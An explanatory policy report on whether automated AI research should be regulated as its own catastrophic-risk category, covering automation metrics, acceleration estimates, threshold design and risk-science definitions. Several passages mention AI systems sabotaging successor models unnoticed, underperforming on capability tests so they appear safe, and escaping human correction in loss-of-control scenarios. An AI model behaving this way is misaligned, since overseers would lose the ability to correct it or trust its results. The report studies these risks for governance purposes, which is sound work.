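# Should automated AI research be regulated as a catastrophic risk category of its own?

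## What automated AI research is and what a risk category does

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. It ranges from partial assistance, such as a model writing a few functions for a programmer, to full automation, in which AI systems run the whole process without human researchers. No company has reached full automation, though several are working towards it. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

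AI companies and some governments keep short lists of the catastrophic risks they expect from advanced AI. Most lists include biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a developer whose model comes close to posing one of these dangers takes on extra duties. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether automated AI research should have its own entry, because they disagree about how much of the research AI actually does and about what an entry is for.

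### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Work on a new one begins with ideas, such as a different mix of training data, a change to the model's design or a better way of rewarding good answers. Researchers write code to test these ideas in small experiments and compare the results. The ideas that do well go into a large training run, which can take three months or more. Meanwhile, other staff write evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do and how it behaves, and watch the run for bugs and unsafe behaviour. A failure at any of these steps can delay all the others.

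Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, building infrastructure and supervising training, while research is largely deciding what to try. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, made a more detailed list of tasks because the standard American database of occupations describes a computer scientist's job too vaguely to track its automation. OpenAI used that list to sort the work of its own agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

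AI has gone furthest in automating the engineering work of AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that the company's staff approved for use in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI agents also monitor training runs and repair the systems that experiments depend on. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team has stopped holding them.

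People still make most of the decisions. OpenAI found that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. Its staff still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The evidence on whether AI can supply research ideas is mixed. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for a second report, in November, complained about their agents' judgement and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped to produce key insights. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a contest on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses and improved performance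 by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar five to seven days. The margin is striking, but someone had already picked the problem and a way to score the answers. The more sceptical *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes poor performance on open-ended work as an unresolved bottleneck, but leaves open whether progress depends on it.

### Current figures

Two numbers come up constantly in this debate, and they measure different things.

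OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents, without human help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they will rise if researchers learn which tasks suit an agent, even if the agent stays the same. The mix of tasks at OpenAI did change during the year. Success rates also varied widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

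Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way to track how much of the company's research AI performs. It reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development there in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index weights each task by the human working time it represents and relies partly on ratings that Claude itself generates, which is a reason for some caution. Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research and did none of it fully autonomously. Chan and colleagues describe the same 26% as work completed autonomously with only high-level supervision, which a hurried reader could take as a stronger claim than Anthropic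 made.

So 46% and 26% can't be compared directly, because a company could have a success rate of 90% and still do nearly all its research by hand if its staff delegated little.

Measures of activity give even larger figures. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. At OpenAI in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Running time is a poor measure of the quality of the output, but it gives some indication of how much work falls to the people who are supposed to check it. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

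None of these figures measures acceleration, meaning a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its indicators because researchers spend more and more of their effort on tasks that agents do badly, and because experiments need computing power that agents cannot supply. Direct evidence of acceleration is scarce and partly secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

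### From a definition to a power to halt

Most examples of risk categories come from frontier safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. Biological weapons are a good example of a risk category because eleven of the twelve policies cover them in some form and hardly anyone disputes that they belong there.

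The category begins with a description of someone causing severe harm. In the OpenAI framework that METR examined, that person is primarily a novice with basic technical training who uses a model to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI uses this scenario to set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives the novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can use connected laboratory equipment to complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

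To find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, developers work with biologists to write questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts. When it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices and checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Most of the frameworks commit developers to drawing out a model's full abilities in such tests, since a model that performs below its best could wrongly appear safe.

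The evaluation result determines what the company must do. At "High", OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release, and security controls during development to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The last resort, if safeguards fall short, is to stop, and METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Legislators can also require companies to publish their thresholds, report evaluation results or admit an outside evaluator. California already requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

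A risk threshold can change a company's research before any model is released, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, and it confined Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of the freed capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total amount of training barely fell.

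Automated AI research seems harder to fit into this sequence. The biological definition describes an act that nearly everyone wants to prevent, whereas AI research is lawful, often valuable, and these companies' main work. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. A threshold would have to separate a dangerous degree or manner of automation from ordinary automation. Among the developers in METR's comparison, some listed automated AI research separately, Microsoft placed it under autonomy, and others left it out.

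### "Pacing the Frontier"

The subject reached a wider public on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for mechanisms to use in future, not for a slower pace now.

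The following month, Fist and colleagues identified three claims in the letter: that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the option to "pace" is a good way to deal with those risks. They noted that the letter gives no specific justification for any of them.

They found some empirical support for the first claim. The length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months. OpenAI and Anthropic leaders have estimated that full automation will arrive around 2028, and a simple forecasting model from METR projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. They judged the other two claims hard to measure and called "pacing" vague. The case for serious risk rests on qualitative arguments, which they could not rule out and thought policymakers should take seriously.

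Their own version of it is conditional. Experts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move people and computing power out of those activities and into either spreading existing AI capabilities or making further automation safer. This resembles the sequence that the frameworks apply to biological weapons, with an activity in place of a weapon. For now, though, Fist and colleagues mostly recommend preparation, such as more transparency from companies and more expertise in government. Members of Congress also introduced a bill to monitor AI self-improvement, which *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, presents as a direct response to the letter.

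### Four possible answers

A **standalone category** would give automated AI research its own threshold and its own duties in law or safety policy. Supporters think the research can lead to catastrophe in ways that other risk categories would miss or catch too late. Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, fear that AI capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt, that people could lose oversight of the systems doing the research, and that whoever controls those systems could escape the usual checks on power. They want governments to require reports on the automation itself, but they do not insist on a separate category.

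Automated AI research can also be treated as **part of loss of control**, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The level of concern then depends on whether researchers still understand what their systems do and can reverse it. A laboratory whose agents did most of the research under close supervision would cause less concern than one whose agents did half of it unsupervised.

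Those who see automated AI research as a **multiplier** of other risks focus on the areas where harm would occur, known as downstream risk domains. Faster research might lead several years sooner to a model that can help someone make a virus, but the virus would still cause the harm, and a threshold for biological weapons applies to the model no matter who or what designed it. On this view, regulators should act in the downstream domains and make sure their tests keep up with the faster pace of research.

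The final position is that automated AI research needs **no special treatment**. AI tools for research may be like other tools that make skilled people more productive, and Fist and colleagues accept that even full automation might only keep progress at its current rate. General rules for AI would then be enough.

A hypothetical case shows how the four positions differ. A company has a model that meets all its safeguards for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The model runs experiments that people choose, and the company now wants to let it choose them too. Under a standalone category, the company would have to test whether this change crosses a threshold and, if it does, report it, add protections or wait. A regulator concerned with loss of control would check whether staff could still notice and undo a bad decision, and would allow the change if they could. Someone who held the multiplier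 view would allow the change but test the next model for biological and cyber abilities sooner than planned. With no special treatment, the company would go ahead.

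## Defining the thing to be regulated

People who want a threshold for automated AI research disagree about what it should measure. The four candidates are the share of research tasks that AI performs, a model's ability to do research, the resulting acceleration of research, and recursive self-improvement (a closed loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones). A company can score high on one and low on another, so the choice determines which companies a rule would cover. It also determines whether outsiders could tell when the rule applied.

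### The share of tasks

Companies already publish versions of this measure, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. The companies hold almost all of the evidence, which includes records of the tasks agents complete, how researchers spend their time, and how the research budget is split between computing power and salaries. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) reviewed such indicators and concluded that many lag, because they record automation that has already taken place. They also warned that a company might understate its figures for fear of government intervention.

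Most of these indicators are ambiguous on their own. If computing takes up a growing share of a company's budget, agents may be replacing staff, or the company may simply be training a larger model. The list of research tasks also changes. Once a tool does a task reliably, researchers may stop counting it as part of their work, and surveys then miss the gain from automation.

A more serious problem is that AI's share of research tasks can be very high while progress continues at its old pace. AI might do nearly everything in a laboratory that still depends on people for one activity, such as setting the direction of research. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI then took over that activity too, progress could speed up dramatically while the indicators barely moved. A threshold based on task share would therefore be least informative during the speedup, when regulators would most need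 it.

### The ability of a model

Research ability offers the earliest warning of the four because testers can measure it before a company relies on the model. Evaluations test whether a model can replicate a published paper, speed up training code or pick the more promising of two ideas. Developers hold the results, but outside testers could produce their own with access to unreleased models.

Most existing tests cover software engineering. Real research has vaguer goals and messier feedback, so a rising score shows that automation is getting closer but not how close it is. Different tests can also give conflicting results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

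Comparisons with unaided humans are getting harder to run. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI helps software developers, a growing share of them said they would not want to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore probably understated how much AI helps.

AI's ability to do research also differs from its use in research. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" once AI can match human researchers' improvements at the same cost. They note that people might still do the work, because adoption is slow or the law requires them to. A threshold based on ability would cover a company that had such a model but kept it switched off.

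### Acceleration and its causes

Acceleration is much closer to what people fear. To detect it, an assessor compares successive models over time, or tracks how quickly the computing power needed for a given score falls. The best public attempt is METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks, METR's team reviewed internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

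METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This was roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived and developers began to make heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. In January 2025, AI was writing only a few per cent of approved code at Anthropic. A company could also speed up by hiring more researchers or buying more chips. A rule triggered by any acceleration would treat all these cases alike, while limiting it to AI-driven acceleration would require a regulator to separate the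 causes.

The regulator would need the company's help to detect acceleration. METR reported that Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it means companies may have the most reason to withhold the best evidence of acceleration. Acceleration is also visible only once it has begun, so whether there is time to act depends on how soon harm would follow.

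### Why doubling output need not double progress

If every researcher at a company worked twice as fast, they would still share the same chips for their experiments. Many would spend the time they saved waiting for results.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a simple model of this. In this model, the pace of algorithmic research is the speed of labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.45. Doubling the speed of labour alone multiplies that pace by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress in the model, and the rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress therefore rises to (2/3 × 1.46) + 1/3, or about 1.3 times its former pace.

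To double progress, researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast. The exponents behind this figure are informed guesses, and with the other values Redwood Research considers plausible, doubling the speed of labour would raise progress by about 15% to 40%.

Anthropic's estimate was far more conservative. Its staff reported that Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, and the company said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Redwood Research was very sceptical of both figures. A regulator who learned that researchers had become six times as productive could conclude from the earlier estimate that progress had more than doubled, and from Anthropic's that it was far from doubling.

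"Productive" can also mean different things. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median increase of threefold in their speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The amount of code produced is an even less reliable measure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers have to measure the effect on overall progress directly, because they cannot infer it from the speed of individual tasks.

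### The closed loop

"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. METR (2026) found that some writers use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for a fully autonomous process. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists two versions from Anthropic's Jack Clark alone, a "maximalist" one in which a system can design its own successor and a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. A statute that left the phrase undefined might cover every frontier developer or none.

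Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, or how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
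- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and put the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The remaining quantity is how much more productive AI research becomes with each extra point on Epoch AI's index, and it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Their rough estimate is about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and rising.

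This is the most exact of the four definitions, but the data behind it are weak. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of 1.5 a year, for the initial training of small models, to a factor of ten a year, for the whole development process. If the true figure were ten and nothing else changed, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. If research effort has grown faster than the model assumes, the threshold would rise instead. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI systems for research. A regulator with such data could watch the loop strengthen and act before it reached the critical point. Nobody outside the companies can do that now, and the companies may not have done the calculation either.

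*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the gains from better AI with the growing difficulty of further progress, using a ratio much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, improvement becomes self-sustaining. No particular level of intelligence corresponds to a ratio of 1, so the same model could fall on either side, depending on how hard the next discovery is. An ability threshold therefore cannot substitute for calculating the ratio.

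### Six hard cases

A usable definition should separate the automated AI research that people worry about from everyday tools such as compilers, automated hyperparameter search and synthetic data. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip, and a good one makes the code run faster. Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix before training, such as how sharply a model adjusts after each error, and an automated search tries many combinations and keeps the best. Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated.

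| Case | Share of tasks | Ability to do research | Acceleration | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that optimises AI code | No, unless it uses AI | No | Slight | Only if AI improves the compiler |
| Automated hyperparameter search | Arguably | Very narrow | Slight | No |
| Coding assistant used by all engineers | Yes, heavily | Partial | Uncertain | Weak |
| AI that designs chips | Only if chip design counts as AI research | Narrow | Yes, after years | Yes, but slow |
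| Synthetic training data | Hardly | None needed | Possible | Yes, on a broad definition |
| Agent that designs and runs a whole training experiment | Tiny, if it happens once | Yes | None from one experiment | Only if the result improves the next AI researcher |

An ordinary compiler is easy to exclude because it involves no AI. The case is less clear when AI improves the underlying code. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model's proposals with automated testing and has improved software that AI development relies on. Such improvements let the next experiments use fewer resources, which creates a feedback loop, though it may be short. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double.

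Hyperparameter search automates a job that researchers once did by hand, but it can do nothing else, and it does not improve when language models do. A rule based on the share of research tasks a system automates would probably exempt it. A company could then have an agent choose what to search for, interpret the results and launch the next search, and still claim the exemption.

Chip design poses a different problem for a definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts better chips among the products of recursive self-improvement, along with better code and data. Chan and colleagues focus on software in their September paper on an intelligence explosion, partly because new hardware takes years to manufacture. They also note that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, so this kind of loop is not new. If the chip designer is a separate company that trains no frontier models,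 a duty on frontier developers would not cover it.

When a model generates synthetic data for training, AI is literally improving AI, although the model needs no understanding of research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes training on self-generated data in a range of practices that ends with AI conducting AI research. Developers already use synthetic data widely for mathematics and coding, so a definition that included it would cover routine work across the industry.

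The agent that runs a whole experiment is closest to what people mean by automated AI research. One automated system has generated ideas, tested them and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that an earlier system of this type, the AI Scientist, worked in environments that people had supplied, which falls well short of open-ended self-improvement. Even so, a definition based on ability handles these cases best, because it is the only one that would clearly include the agent, and it would leave out the compiler, the search and the synthetic data. It would not show whether a company was using the model or whether progress was speeding up.

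### The specification dilemma

Legislators can set a precise threshold or a vague one, and both have drawbacks. A precise threshold gives companies a number to check, but the number is a proxy for the event people fear and may not track it. A vague threshold, such as "dangerous acceleration", covers the feared event by definition, but a company could dispute every finding and a court would have nothing to measure. One researcher whom Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed also complained that the more concrete a red line is, the looser its connection to an intelligence explosion.

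Anthropic has already run into the problem in watching for a doubling in the pace of progress. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company was already above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models might well have crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from them was low.

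An early warning should come before the danger, so low risk at the threshold is not a flaw in itself. The bigger problem is that even assessors with unusual access could not get a precise answer from a precise numerical threshold.

A threshold can also be set too late. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument overlooked that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation. Other definitions are exact but impossible to test. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines "parity" as the point at which removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the humans, but no company will remove all its researchers to test this.

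Using several indicators together would help with some of this, and Chan and colleagues recommend it because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. If spending on computing rises, for example, data on how the chips are used can show whether the money went to research agents or to a larger training run. An increase in AI's role in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-written work rose at the same time. But most of the indicators lag, and most come from the company under scrutiny, which could distort several at once to hide its progress. Someone also has to decide what combination is too much. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, observe that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its published metrics would trigger limits.

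They propose testing whether people understand the research instead. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. This is easier to enforce than a limit on acceleration, since auditors can grade an explanation much as examiners grade a thesis defence. But the proposal addresses only the loss of understanding, not speed, so a company could pass every audit and still accelerate.

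Expert judgement is more flexible than a fixed formula. METR's assessors could weigh benchmarks against interviews, allow for changes in computing power and say how confident they were, none of which a formula does well. But experts with much the same public information reach very different answers. In April, Redwood Research guessed that AI's help was equivalent to making Anthropic's staff 1.55 times faster, while the staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A company that faces legal penalties will want to know beforehand what the experts will conclude, and the public cannot check a judgement that rests on redacted evidence.

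A regulator could instead begin with a rough threshold and revise it. Some revision is unavoidable because tests become too easy as models improve. By early 2026, one Claude model had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Regular revision would also let officials correct a measure that no longer tracked what it was meant to, and make it harder for companies to arrange their work around a fixed number. But the agency would have to revise the threshold quickly enough to keep up with the acceleration it was meant to detect, and would need data that companies now keep private.

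The precision a threshold needs depends on what happens when a company crosses it. If the company only has to hand over more data or admit an outside assessor, a rough test of research ability, combined with a check on how the company uses the model, would probably be good enough. If the company has to stop work, it will contest the measurement, and METR's range for Anthropic was wide, from barely above the old pace to almost three times that pace.

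## Hazard, harm pathway or risk factor

A rule for automated AI research needs a reason as well as a threshold, and the reason depends on how the research would lead to harm. The research could be a hazard, an activity that can itself cause harm. It could be one step in a harm pathway, a chain that leads from an activity to injury, death or large-scale damage. Or it could be a risk factor, which makes harms from other pathways more likely or more severe. A risk factor may still need its own regulatory category, although people who call automated AI research a multiplier, and so describe it as a risk factor, often conclude that it doesn't.

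### Definitions from risk science

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines terms for governments preparing for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. UNDRR's *Hazard* defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society or the economy, or degrade the environment. The definition excludes armed conflict and other social instability or tension covered by international humanitarian law and national legislation. AI research is a human activity that could disrupt an economy, so it is a hazard under this definition even if nobody dies from it, as is any technology that puts large numbers of people out of work.

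A risk driver, or risk factor, is a condition that leaves people more exposed or vulnerable to disaster, or less able to cope. UNDRR's *Underlying disaster risk drivers* lists poverty, rapid unplanned urbanisation and a lack of regulation, among others. An earthquake is a hazard, and badly built housing in a fast-growing city is one reason it kills so many people. PreventionWeb's *Hazard* gives the formula risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, so an earthquake in an empty desert poses no disaster risk, however strong it is. The boundary between hazards and drivers is unclear even in disaster risk reduction. UNDRR counts viruses as hazards but lists pandemics as drivers, and it says deforestation and sea-level rise may be drivers rather than hazards in themselves.

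Engineers use a different scheme. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a risk source as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with something else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a hazard as a particular kind of risk source, one with a property or state that can cause harm once something activates it, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Poor data and unclear lines of authority are risk sources but not hazards, because neither is harmful by nature. Automated AI research is a risk source in this sense. Whether it is also a hazard depends on whether the danger lies in the research or in the models that come out of it.

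In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) mostly locates the danger in the models. Chin traces each catastrophe from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Automated AI research would come before the hazard, as the activity that produces it. But Chin admits that telling hazards from other risk sources is partly subjective.

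### Ord's button

The philosopher Toby Ord gave "risk factor" a more general meaning in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He took the idea from public health, where statisticians count deaths by disease but also estimate how much illness would be avoided if nobody smoked.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord distinguishes existential risks from risk factors. An asteroid is an existential risk because the impact itself could destroy humanity. A war between great powers is a risk factor because it would reduce cooperation and lead to more weapons, making other catastrophes harder to prevent. Ord guesses that ruling out such a war for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total risk at one in six, so great-power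 war would account for roughly one in sixty.

This method puts risks and risk factors on the same scale. The same thing can be both a risk and a risk factor, and because the two overlap, their sizes need not add up to the total risk. Ord's best guess is that climate change has about a one in a thousand chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe this century. He thinks it contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points as a risk factor.

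Ord's factors can act on any part of a harm pathway, whereas the UN's drivers mainly affect the people and places exposed to a hazard. Automated AI research fits Ord's definition better, because its most obvious effect would be to produce dangerous models sooner. It fits the UN's definition only to the extent that it makes society less able to cope. But Ord considers only existential catastrophe, and AI safety policies also cover much less severe attacks.

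*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there may be no meaningful difference between the two. If a catastrophe X is more likely given a factor Y, then Y is also more likely given X, because P(X|Y) > P(X) and P(Y|X) > P(Y) are both equivalent to P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y). This doesn't show which one causes the other. A reply to the post says that what counts as a factor depends on what someone is trying to change. A biosecurity official will treat war as an outside factor, while a diplomat trying to prevent a war may treat bioterrorism as one. The reply is right, and it explains why Ord's button is useful. The button changes one thing and lets the rest of the world respond, so it isolates the effect of that change, which a correlation does not.

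### If every other danger were contained

A similar thought experiment can test the multiplier view. Suppose every downstream risk domain had perfect safeguards. No model could help anyone make a virus, no AI-assisted cyberattack could succeed, and people could always correct or stop their AI systems. Would automated AI research still cause harm?

The strongest argument for a separate category is that automated AI research could concentrate power. The first company to automate its research might gain a lead that nobody could close, and then use it to dominate rivals or governments. This would not require a virus or a cyberattack, and the company's AI systems would be following its instructions.

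The list of domains may also be incomplete. Ord told 80,000 Hours that scientists did not think of nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983, although nuclear weapons had existed since 1945. For decades, people had worried that a nuclear war could end humanity, but they did not know about one of the main ways it might. Automated AI research could likewise create dangers that nobody has listed, and safeguards in the known domains would not cover them.

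The best argument for "no" is that each of these scenarios ends in a harm that could have its own entry. Legislators could add extreme concentration of power to the list, along with new dangers as people discovered them. If perfect safeguards covered all of these harms, the research would produce only code, papers and the weights of new models, which injure no one until a person or an AI system does something with them. A company that fully automated its research but never used or released the results would put its researchers out of work without causing a catastrophe.

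Logically, "no" is the better answer, but only because the list can grow to include any harm someone thinks of. The assumption of perfect safeguards also hides a difference between the domains. A government can guard against biological weapons without going through AI companies, for example by having laboratories screen orders for DNA. In a loss of control, however, the systems that escape could be the ones doing the research. In Chin's pathway for a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, and most of the safeguards come before it exists, including halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Chin took the scenario from a work of fiction, so it shows where a safeguard could go but is little evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

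Automated AI research is a risk factor for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it can be part of the harm pathway for loss of control. Perfect safeguards against loss of control would therefore have to include some control over that research.

### Automation without acceleration, and the reverse

Automation and acceleration may arrive together, but they can also come apart, and they do not cause the same problems.

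Suppose a company hands all its research to AI systems, but a shortage of computing power keeps progress at its old pace. A model that could help someone make a virus would arrive no sooner, and governments would have just as long to prepare. The biological and cyber risks would hardly change. But people might stop understanding how the company's models were built, and flaws or sabotage could pass from one model to the next without anyone noticing. Power would also be more concentrated, since executives would no longer need the cooperation of hundreds of researchers who could refuse or speak out.

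A company could also double its pace by hiring more people, buying more chips or finding a better training method, while humans still do all the research. This is plausible because progress also sped up in 2024, before AI wrote much of the code at leading companies. Dangerous models would arrive sooner and defenders would have less time, just as they would if AI had caused the speedup. But the researchers would still know what they had built and why.

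A rule meant to protect preparation time should depend on how fast AI progresses, whatever the cause. If the aim is to preserve human oversight, the rule should depend on whether people or AI systems do the research, even when progress is slow. A single category for automated AI research makes most sense if automation would speed up progress far more than hiring or better chips could, or if the speed of automated research would make it harder to supervise.

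### The views of 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how AI researchers see this question. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

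Most of them gave reasons that describe a risk factor. Field and colleagues found the idea of a "meta risk", which amplifies all other AI risks, in 18 transcripts. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." A fear of adaptation lag, in which AI develops faster than institutions and human understanding can follow, appeared in 17. Concentration of power came up in only six, as did the loss of jobs or human relevance. In three, participants worried that commercial pressure would push companies to use the technology too quickly.

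The researchers mostly worried about harms that would arrive by other routes, but they still ranked automated AI research near the top and saw its effect on other risks as a reason to give it priority. Not all of them expected an intelligence explosion. In sixteen transcripts, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two participants clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. Participants at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles.

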